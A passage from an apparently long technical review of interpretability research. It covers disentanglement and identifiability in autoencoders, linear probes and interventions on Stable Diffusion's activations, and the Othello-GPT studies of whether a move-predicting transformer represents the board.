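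On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed, and no method was consistently best. Settings and seeds together matter more than the method, as Locatello and colleagues conclude, but the setting adds only 22 points, fewer than the method explains. The seed is the main problem, because nobody can choose a good one in advance.

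Someone without labels would therefore need another way to recognise a good model. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and similar quantities were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Settings that had worked elsewhere were not much help either. Locatello and colleagues picked the best-scoring setting on one random seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on another. With the same data and the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on different data, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was also different.

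Most of the methods made the randomly drawn latent variables less correlated, as intended, but researchers usually read the encoder's means, which generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. The scores can also disagree. The mutual information gap takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor and measures the difference in how much they carry. A β-VAE that stores rotation as a sine and a cosine would score almost zero for rotation, although the representation is sensible. Five of the six scores were correlated to some degree, but the longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences between them.

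Representations with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although this benefit was one of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, since few of their models may have been well disentangled. They fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

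### Information that fixes the axes

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. The disc model is not identifiable. Much of the later research is about what must be added to make a model identifiable, usually in the weaker sense that the latent variables can still be reordered and each can be rescaled separately.

One possible form of weak supervision is to supply pairs of pictures that share a property. Suppose the two discs in each pair have the same size but different brightness, and neither property is labelled. One variable in the original code stays constant within each pair, while both variables in the rotated code change, so a method that looks for a constant variable can reject the rotation. If the discs in each pair share both size and position, however, any mixture of those two also stays constant, so the pairs separate size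 and position from the other variables but not from each other.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, instead add a second observation for each data point, such as a class label or the time of recording. They assume that

- the latent variables are independent once this second observation is known, and each follows a distribution from a broad family that includes the Gaussian;
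- the decoder, apart from added noise, never gives two latent vectors the same output;
- with n latent variables and k adjustable parameters for each, the second observation takes at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters differ enough between them.

In the disc example, suppose the pictures come from several factories, and in one of them size has a spread of 2 and brightness a spread of 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the two new variables have a correlation of −0.6 within that factory. This correlation violates the first assumption, which rules out the rotated code. If only the spreads vary between factories, k is 1, and the theorem requires three factories to rule out every alternative that a nonlinear decoder allows. If the means vary as well, it requires five.

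If the factories differ only in their average size and brightness, the problem returns, because each still produces a round Gaussian cloud and the rotated clouds are equally round. Khemakhem and colleagues prove this exception. Their guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a training process that finds the best solution. On artificial data with five hidden variables and 40 groups, their model recovered the variables with an average correlation above 95%, while an ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed. The data were designed to satisfy the assumptions, so the experiment shows that the method can work when they hold. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in their proof for discrete data and withdrew that claim.

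Labels can make latent variables easier to interpret, even without a theorem that guarantees it. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) trained a model that uses only a few of its latent variables for each picture, and added a penalty when pictures of the same class use different ones. Boots, sandals and sneakers then shared more variables with one another than with other clothing. The penalty applies only within a class, so it did not directly impose this overlap between kinds of footwear.

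Some assumptions need no extra data. Moran and Aragam describe a 2022 proof by Bohdan Kivva and others that assumes the prior consists of several distinct Gaussian clusters, so that a rotation would disturb their arrangement. The proof also assumes that the decoder is piecewise linear and never gives two latent vectors the same output. Another approach assumes that each latent variable has some observed features that depend on it alone. That is plausible for gene activity, where a biological process may control its own set of genes, but less so for pixels, since almost any pixel can change with size, position and brightness.

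### Causes among the latent variables

A more basic weakness of all the models with independent factors is that real factors often depend on one another, as age and glasses do in photographs of faces. Causal representation learning, which Moran and Aragam review, allows for this by treating the latent variables as causes and effects of one another. The goal is to recover both the variables and the graph of causal links between them.

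Observation alone is again insufficient, so most of the results rely on interventions in the process that produced the data. Biologists, for instance, can switch off one gene at a time and measure the activity of all the others. An intervention is called perfect if it cuts the chosen variable off from all its causes. What the researchers can recover depends on the assumptions, and Moran and Aragam set out several cases:

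- If the observations are a linear mixture of the latent variables, and these affect one another linearly, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the graph. With fewer, it is impossible in general.
- If the mixture is nonlinear but smooth and reversible, one perfect intervention per variable still suffices, provided the latent variables are Gaussian and affect one another linearly. This recovers the variables as well as the graph.
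- If the interventions only weaken or alter the influence of the causes, the graph can show which variables are ancestors of which, but not every direct link, and the proof needs a further assumption that the graph has few arrows.
- Without the assumption of linear effects, two of the main results require at least two perfect interventions per latent variable.

These conditions are hard to meet. A laboratory can switch off genes, but nobody can list every factor behind a collection of photographs, let alone intervene perfectly on each one. Moran and Aragam add that, as of January 2026, the field has no general framework for fitting such models, and that researchers know little about how the methods behave when data is limited or an assumption is wrong. An identifiable variable may also mean nothing to a person. Principal components, for example, are well defined but often hard to interpret.

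### Changing one latent variable as a test

Interventions are much easier inside a trained model, where an experimenter can change any latent variable. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) uses them to correct a weakness in the usual disentanglement scores, which are based only on the encoder. A latent variable may correlate with size in the encoder's output but have no effect on the decoder's output.

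Their test replaces one latent variable j with a new random value, decodes the result into a picture, and encodes the picture again. If h(z) is the vector that comes back from decoding and re-encoding z, and z′ is z with variable j replaced, the response of variable k is

Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²]

A latent variable's response to its own replacement is about 1 if decoding and re-encoding preserve the new value, and near 0 if the decoder ignores the variable. If changing variable 1 also changes variable 2, the two probably describe a single property together, as the sine and cosine of a rotation angle do.

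This matrix is computed without labels, so it can't detect the rotated axes. In the disc example, a matching encoder returns u₁ and u₂ as accurately as it returned z₁ and z₂, so both codes produce the same perfect matrix. To find out what the variables mean, Leeb and colleagues use pictures with known factors. They restrict the replacement values to those found in pictures that differ in only one factor, and record how strongly each latent variable responds. Their causal disentanglement score is the sum of each variable's largest response divided by the sum of all responses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

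Suppose one variable responds 0.8 to size and 0.2 to brightness, and another responds 0.1 and 0.9. The ratio is (0.8 + 0.9)/2.0 = 0.85, which rescales to 0.70. The original disc code would score 1. In the rotated code each variable responds equally to both factors, so the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0. The test still relies on the model's own encoder, so it misses any change in the picture that the encoder does not pick up.

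## Stable Diffusion: depth and image meaning inside a denoising network

A GAN generates an image from a single latent vector, but a diffusion model builds one over many passes, so it is less obvious where to look for what a diffusion model has learned. Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model from 2022 whose weights anyone can download.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

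During training, a program mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a is close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. The network receives x and the noise level, and learns to estimate ε. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, set out how these estimates produce a picture in DDIM, a deterministic version of the procedure:

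1. Start with pure noise as x, and have the network compute its estimate, ε̂.
2. Work out the clean image that this implies: x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a.
3. Mix x̂₀ with the same ε̂ again at a slightly lower noise level, where b is a little larger than a: x′ = √b · x̂₀ + √(1 − b) · ε̂.
4. Repeat with x′ until no noise remains.

A single pixel with x₀ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5 has the noisy value 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88 at a = 0.36. If the network estimates the noise correctly, step 2 gives (0.88 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.8, and with b = 0.64 the next value is 0.94. In practice, the first estimates of the clean image are blurry, because very many pictures are compatible with a heavily noised image, and later passes sharpen them. Only the starting noise is random, so that noise and the prompt together determine the picture.

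Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed image. A variational autoencoder reduces a 512 × 512 pixel image to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per position, and its decoder turns the grid back into pixels at the end. The denoising network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages to an 8 × 8 bottleneck, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry activations from the first half to the second without passing through the bottleneck. The prompt enters through attention layers at several levels.

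In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise, the compressed image and the network's activations could each count as the latent space. The starting noise determines the picture only together with the prompt. The compressed image determines the pixels, but it forms only as the network removes the noise, and it resembles a shrunken picture more than a list of properties. The activations differ at every layer and in every pass, so a run of 15 passes produces 240 sets from the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers alone.

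### Depth and the main object

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures without depth information. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether its activations nevertheless represent how far away each part of a scene is and which part is the main object. They generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each, and kept 617. They discarded mainly corrupted pictures, pictures without depth (such as black-and-white comics) and pictures with no identifiable main object. To label the finished pictures, they used two other networks, TRACER to outline the main object and MiDaS to estimate the relative depth of every pixel.

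Each probe is a small linear model that computes a weighted sum of the channels at each position on a layer's grid. The weights are the same at every position, so the probe cannot by itself memorise where objects usually appear. Chen and colleagues fitted the probes to 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371. They scored predictions of the main object with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the true and predicted regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. If the true region covers 50 pixels, the probe marks 40 and the two share 36, the score is 72/90, or 0.8. They scored depth predictions with the root mean square error (RMSE).

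| Source of the activations | Pass | Main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best score | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Variational autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The untrained baseline scores far below the trained network, but the autoencoder's scores are the more useful comparison because they indicate how much can be read from the compressed image alone. For the main object, the autoencoder scores 0.71 at the last pass, and the probe closes 48% of the gap between that and a perfect score of 1. At pass 5, the autoencoder scores only 0.15 and the probe closes 81% of the gap, so the early result is the stronger evidence. The decoded picture still looks like noise to a person at that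 stage. MiDaS could not detect the layout of one hotel room until pass 11, whereas the probe detected it at pass 5.

The baseline for the early steps may be too low, however, because the autoencoder, TRACER and MiDaS all learned from clean pictures, and only the denoising network receives the prompt. A fairer comparison would be a network trained to find objects in noisy compressed images and given the prompt.

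To test whether the denoising network uses these representations, Chen and colleagues moved the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each dimension. They then adjusted the activations in the second half of the U-Net until the probe, with its weights fixed, predicted the object in the new position. They did this in the first five passes, then let the network finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. The median overlap between the moved outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. Without the intervention it would have been 0.46, since a large object still overlaps its shifted outline. A similar edit of the depth map, in the first three passes, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Changes made only in later passes did not move the object effectively.

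The objects therefore moved roughly where the probe's directions predicted, though often not all the way. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the main object's position. The evidence for depth is also causal but less specific, because shifting a whole depth map moves the outlines of objects along with their distances. In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth map and increased its distance. The object in the picture became blurrier, as distant backgrounds often are in photographs, and in one example smaller. But they had shrunk the inserted object in the depth map to respect perspective, so only the blur is informative, and they show only a few examples. A map of relative distances is also a modest world model, since it doesn't represent how the objects would move.

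### The bottleneck as a space for editing

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for editing directions in the bottleneck activations, which they named h-space. To edit a photograph, they first run the denoising backwards to find noise that regenerates it. They then denoise it again, adding a shift Δh to the bottleneck activations h over part of the run. The altered noise estimate goes only into the implied clean image. In the notation above, the rule given in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) is

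x′ = √b · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − b) · ε̂(h)

They leave the second term unchanged because changing ε̂ in both terms would have nearly cancelling effects. Raising ε̂ lowers x̂₀ in the first term but raises the second term. With a = 0.36 and b = 0.37, raising ε̂ by 1 in both terms changes x′ by only −0.017, while raising it in the first term alone changes x′ by −0.811.

Kwon and colleagues trained the shifts with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. They reported that one shift has much the same effect on different pictures, that a larger shift has a proportionally larger effect, and that the shifts are consistent across passes. They tested models trained on narrow collections, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found directions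 for pose, smile, gender and age among the principal components of h-space, and could add smiles by vector arithmetic, as in GANs. When they inserted one face's bottleneck activations while generating another, the person changed but the background stayed the same, so even in these models the bottleneck does not determine the whole picture.

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, tried the same swap in Stable Diffusion. They generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts, and inserting the h-space activations of one into the other had an "almost imperceptible effect". The depth probes are consistent with this. Of the six layers that Chen and colleagues compare at the last pass, the bottleneck had the largest error, 0.594, against 0.474 for the best layer. However, the bottleneck's coarse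 8 × 8 grid makes it harder to predict a detailed depth map.

Other experiments do find meaning in the bottleneck. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded a latent diffusion model's bottleneck activations for descriptions of people at work, with and without words for gender. For pilots, the activations for the neutral description were closer to those for the male version than to those for the female one, and CLIP classified only 1.67% of the pictures generated from neutral descriptions as showing women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and CLIP classified 58% of the pictures as showing women. But the prompt also affects the picture by other routes, so this agreement does not show that the picture depends on the bottleneck.

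Zeng and colleagues also intervened by averaging the activations for captions about square dishes and adding the average while the model generated "a photo of food". This produced a square plate, and adding the average for pots as well produced a square pot. These results may differ from those of the swapping experiment because the changes differed in strength. Swapping replaces activations with others that the network ordinarily produces, whereas adding an average can push them outside their usual range. Such a change could affect the image even if the network doesn't rely much on the bottleneck in normal use.

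Reports also differ on how stable h-space is. Zeng and colleagues and *SCALEX* (2025) found the raw activations noisy and inconsistent from pass to pass. They each used a modified model that gives a usable reading in one pass. But in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), pictures by different artists form separate clusters in h-space at every noise level shown. These findings are compatible, because an average over many pictures can be stable even if single readings are not.

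### Reading attributes from inverted noise

DDIM inversion runs the DDIM sampler backwards to find a starting noise for a given image. Each backward step should use the network's noise estimate for the noisier image, but the step hasn't produced that image yet, so the program uses the estimate for the current, cleaner image instead. The resulting error is small if the steps are small.

In *The Universal Normal Embedding*, Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026) used three models of the Stable Diffusion family to convert 19,867 celebrity photographs back into noise. They reduced each noise vector from 16,384 numbers to 500 principal components and fitted a linear probe for each of 40 attributes, such as smiling. On the 3,974 test photographs, these probes were only slightly less accurate than probes on CLIP and on DINOv3, an image-recognition network trained without text. Moving the noise along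 a probe's direction and then denoising it changed the face's smile, gender or apparent age. Subtracting a projection, as in InterFaceGAN, reduced unwanted changes.

Tasker and colleagues take this as support for the broad hypothesis that the representations in generators and recognition networks are noisy linear views of one shared Gaussian space. Accuracy can overstate performance on rare attributes such as baldness, as it may have for glasses in InterFaceGAN. In a supplementary comparison with a measure that avoids this problem, raw pixels did substantially worse than inverted noise.

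Inverted noise is what remains after the trained network has processed a photograph 50 times. The probe could be reading traces of the photograph that the inversion failed to remove, or an arrangement of its content that the network computed. The noise for a new picture comes from a random number generator, which contains no information about faces, so the probe's results on inverted noise don't show that noise in general contains knowledge of faces.

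There is good evidence that inverted noise keeps traces of the original image. Staniszewski and colleagues measured the strongest correlations between nearby values in seven models. These averaged about 0.04 in true noise, but in inverted noise they ranged from 0.045, for a model trained on celebrity faces, to 0.498. The coarse shapes of objects were sometimes visible in the inverted noise. The inversion error arises mostly in the first backward steps and is largest in smooth areas such as sky. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) reports that when denoising starts from inverted noise, the network's attention immediately focuses on where the object was in the original photograph, whereas it has no clear focus when denoising starts from random noise.

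Tasker and colleagues tested whether inverted noise follows a bell curve, and it passed about as often as true noise. But they tested random projections, each a sum of thousands of values, and such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever structure the values have. Tests on separate values can also miss structure. In *OSVE* (2026), inverted images pass normality tests value by value, yet coarse patterns carry about seven times as much energy as fine ones, whereas in true noise the two carry equal amounts. That method uses a separately trained encoder instead of DDIM, so its result is only an analogy for DDIM inversion.

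Leftover traces probably don't explain the whole result. If they did, the attributes should be easy to read from the compressed image itself. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) found that a linear probe did very poorly at classifying everyday objects from such images, though aligned faces may be easier. The choice of network also mattered, as noise from a smaller model trained only on celebrity faces gave clearly worse probes. The network's computation probably makes the attributes easier to read, in which case the knowledge is in its weights.

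Three controls would help to settle this, but Tasker and colleagues report none of them. The first is to fit the same probes to the compressed photographs, and the second is to invert the photographs with an untrained network. The third, and most direct, is to generate faces from fresh random noise, label the faces and try to predict the labels from that noise. Their claim about a shared space would need more evidence than this, because attributes can be easy to decode and yet account for little of a representation. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), two networks recovered the hidden factors equally well, although much of the variation in one network's activations was unrelated to those factors.

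### One internal space or many

Schaerf (2025) argues in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that the phrase "the latent space" carries assumptions from GANs over to diffusion models. People expect any point in a latent space to give a sensible picture, nearby points to give similar pictures, distances to match perceived similarity, and moving through the space to change the picture noticeably. Schaerf finds no part of a diffusion model that meets all four expectations. The starting noise meets the first, but small changes to it soon lead to a very different picture, and it mainly affects composition. Text vectors strongly influence the picture, but the midpoint between the vector for a dog and the vector for an astronomer on a horse produced the interior of a room.

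The main evidence comes from swapping activations layer by layer. In Stable Diffusion, Schaerf and colleagues copied the activations of one group of skip connections from a picture of an elephant on the savannah into the generation of a zebra. The resulting image had the elephant's outline and the savannah, with the zebra's stripes and colours. Two of the three connections in the group accounted for most of the layout. Starting the swap after the first 15% of the denoising distorted the main object, which roughly matches the period in which Chen and colleagues could move the main object.

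The contrast with GANs is probably overstated. Layers specialise in GANs as well, which is why Härkönen and colleagues had to restrict many edits to certain layers. If the procedure is deterministic, a diffusion model's starting noise and prompt also determine the entire picture. But nobody has found a compact vector in a diffusion model that determines the picture and also has directions a person can name.

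Schaerf found layers for structure, content and surface detail in almost every diffusion model examined, but their location varied between models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the most important layers are late in the first half of the U-Net. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL they are in and just after the bottleneck, and in Kandinsky they are entirely in the second half. A direction found in the bottleneck of a face generator is therefore weak evidence of what the bottleneck does in another model.

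## Othello-GPT: a board position inside a move predictor

Researchers testing whether Stable Diffusion represents depth had to rely on another network's estimate of the true depth. A board game avoids this problem because a short program can compute the exact position from the list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to test whether a transformer that receives only lists of moves forms a representation of the board.

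### The game and the training

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A legal move has to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same player, and all trapped discs turn over. Black can open with C5, for example, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5. D5 is now black, but it never appears in a list of moves because the four central squares are full from the start. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

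Li and colleagues trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It had eight layers and 512 activations per position in the sequence. Its vocabulary had one word for each of the 60 playable squares, and each game was a sequence of up to 60 words. The model was not given the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. Since the moves are random, the best a model can do is divide its probability among all the legal ones.

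On new games, the trained model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another model, trained on championship games, of which far fewer were available, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Garg retested the released model on 1,000 new random games and found that 99.94% of its predictions were legal. A player with no legal move must pass. The list of moves does not mark passes, but 98.67% of the predictions right after a pass were still legal.

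There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all, but it might have relied on games it had seen. Li and colleagues tested this by training a new model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A model that relied on recall would have no game to recall after a C5 opening, yet the new model's error rate on unseen games was only 0.02%. Some positions in the missing quarter also arise in other games through a different order of moves, but this doesn't help the model recall a sequence, because it receives only moves. The test rules out plain memorisation of games, but the model could still have relied on shorter regularities, such as a particular square usually becoming legal once certain others are full.

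### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 53%. These are the lowest error rates they found in any of the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
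| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe was wrong for about 26% of squares, hardly better than the linear probe, so training accounts for most of the difference, not the probe's ability to compute the board by itself. The error rate on the untrained network is still below 53% because the activations partly reveal which squares are occupied.

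The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, only a few points lower than its error on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe would report a slightly different board, B′, with one disc in the other colour. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation vector x in small steps:

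x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L measures how far that prediction is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary probe training uses the same kind of step, but changes the probe's weights and keeps x fixed.

When Li and colleagues changed a single layer, the next layer partly restored the old colour because it also draws on activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. They therefore repeated the change at every layer from the fourth to the last.

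They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on B′. If B′ allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. For example, if B′ allows nine moves and eight of the model's top nine are legal, there are two errors, one for the illegal prediction and one for the missing legal move.

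After the activations were changed, the model averaged 0.12 errors on 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play, compared with 2.68 without the change. Each wrong choice counts as two errors, so 0.12 means about one wrong choice in 17 positions. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These positions can't have appeared in its training games, so the later layers must be computing the legal moves from the colours in the representation. The effect is also more exact than in Stable Diffusion, where objects often moved only part of the way.

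Li and colleagues also changed each square in turn to map which discs a given prediction depended on. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always just the discs that made the predicted move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other discs also mattered, which makes sense because expert players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

### Mine and yours

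The representation turned out to be linear after all. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe with these labels was correct for 90.9% of squares in the first layer and 99.6% in the best one. With black and white labels, its accuracy never exceeded about 75%.

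The reason is that absolute colour is a product of two things. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = r × t

Suppose the activations encode r and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, ar + bt + k, which would have to be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A disc is black if r and t are both 1 or both −1, which requires

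a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0

Adding these gives 2k > 0. A disc is white if r and t differ, which requires

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

Adding these inequalities gives 2k < 0, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can solve the problem with two hidden units, which are enough to compute |r + t|. This value is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

This also explains the linear probe's score of 75%. About 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognises all of these and guesses the colour of every disc at random would score 47% + 53%/2, or about 74%.

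The relative code suits the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network needs only one version of each rule. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same code in networks they trained themselves. In the third and fourth layers of their eight-layer network, almost every attention head attended only to the moves of one player, either the one about to move or the opponent.

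With a linear representation, changing the board takes only an addition. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations of each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 for the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the change.

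These results show more about the form of the representation than the gradient method does, because that method can alter the activations in any way that satisfies a flexible probe. They are consistent with the earlier finding that the network represents and uses the board. But the first linear probes failed because of the labels the researchers chose, and other probes may have failed for the same reason.

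### How much the list of moves gives away

Much of a 99% score could still come from simple facts about the moves. The untrained baseline reported by Nanda and colleagues doesn't show how much, because it scored only 34% to 37%, worse than always answering "empty". Garg computed a better baseline from three sets of facts, each including the one before. None of them involves working out which discs turn over.

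| Source of the prediction | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also whether either player used the square in the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe on the activations | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The richest set of facts, which describes the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped, already gives an accuracy of 0.80. The linear probe for black and white scores lower, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The 0.80 comes from a nonlinear method. A linear method, which may be a fairer comparison for a linear probe, still reaches 0.76 using the same facts.

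With the relative labels, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling, which is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45%, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original experiment. Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.3%, which would be about 90% of the headroom, but they measured it on different games.

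Garg points out that a floor with approximate rules for flips would be higher. Nobody has measured how much higher, which matters because some researchers believe the network has learned such rules.

### A world model or a collection of local rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of the board representation to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your own game of Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The interventions are good evidence for both steps, but they don't show how the network carries them out.

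Computing which squares are empty is simple. A square outside the centre is empty until it appears in the list of moves, and attention heads in the first layer pass this information on to later positions. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could then distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The colour of a disc is harder to compute because later moves can flip it.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme run by Neel Nanda, describes a neuron in the second layer that implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often correct, since a disc on A4 can trap discs on B4 and C4 against another on D4. But the neuron does not check the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong, and the network then needs more layers to compute the correct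 board. The neuron also covers only this part of the board, whereas a programmer would write a single rule that applies to every row.

The network seems to check legality in a similarly piecemeal way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers looked for neurons that become active when a pattern for a particular move is present, and scored them by F1, which is 1 if a neuron gives no false alarms and misses nothing. For 75.2% of the patterns, neurons in three of the later layers scored above 0.99. Switching off such neurons in the middle and later layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised that probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. The researchers' best guess is that the network has learned many independent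 rules, though they can't rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

A transformer's design makes it likely to learn piecemeal rules. The obvious algorithm replays the game from the start and turns over the trapped discs after each move. That can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. The network also can't simply build on the boards it computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the sixth layer, the computation for move 21 can't use it until the seventh, when the board after move 21 should already be complete. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* makes this argument and suggests that the network has to work from earlier boards that are only probably correct.

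Another commenter doubts that local rules and an algorithm are alternatives. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If the checks ran in parallel, as they do in a transformer, they could look like unrelated rules even though a few lines of code had produced them all. The distinction then depends on whether a short description would generate the network's rules. The A4 neuron does not settle this, because other neurons may apply the matching rule in other rows. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does find some regularity in the representation itself, where the directions for different squares and colours share structure.

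The experiment with impossible positions does not settle the question either. Flipping one disc can make a position impossible to reach while each line of discs still resembles lines from training, and whether a move is legal depends on individual lines. A network with good rules about lines could therefore predict the right moves. A fairer test would need lines that never occurred in training.

Late in the game, the network may also find legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. The result held when the probes had to read only 90% of the board, or only the discs that make the moves legal. Much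 simpler rules could be enough when few empty squares are left, since most of them may be legal. But flipping a disc in the second half of the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network also continues to use the board.

The two sides disagree less than it seems from their labels, because the A4 neuron writes to the same representation of the board that the probes read, so local rules could be how the network computes the board. The evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model is very good if a world model only has to represent the current state, but much weaker if it also has to contain the rules in a general form. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows for a mixture, in which a network has a world model that only partly explains its behaviour, and gives Othello-GPT as an example.

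### Smaller and retrained networks

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. A linear probe read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where its accuracy was 91%. That is about halfway from Garg's floor of 81% to perfect accuracy, so even one layer seems to account for some of the flips.

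Hazineh and colleagues then changed the activations of a one-layer network to match a different board, but its predictions did not change to suit it. A likely reason is that the network has no later layer to use the board information that a probe can read from these activations. They go straight to the final linear step, which turns them into a score for each move. Legality depends on combinations of discs, which a linear step can't compute from the discs' separate directions. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several variants of Othello, similarly notes that changes made after the last of eight layers can alter the output but come too late to change the computation that produced it.

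The network nevertheless predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. Mostly legal play is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a board, and the interventions on larger networks matter much more. A network with four layers and one attention head already responded to interventions much as the eight-layer network did. In the eight-layer network, interventions on the middle layers worked best and those on the last two had no effect, even though probes were about as accurate on the last two layers as on any others. But Hazineh and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that they had to change several.

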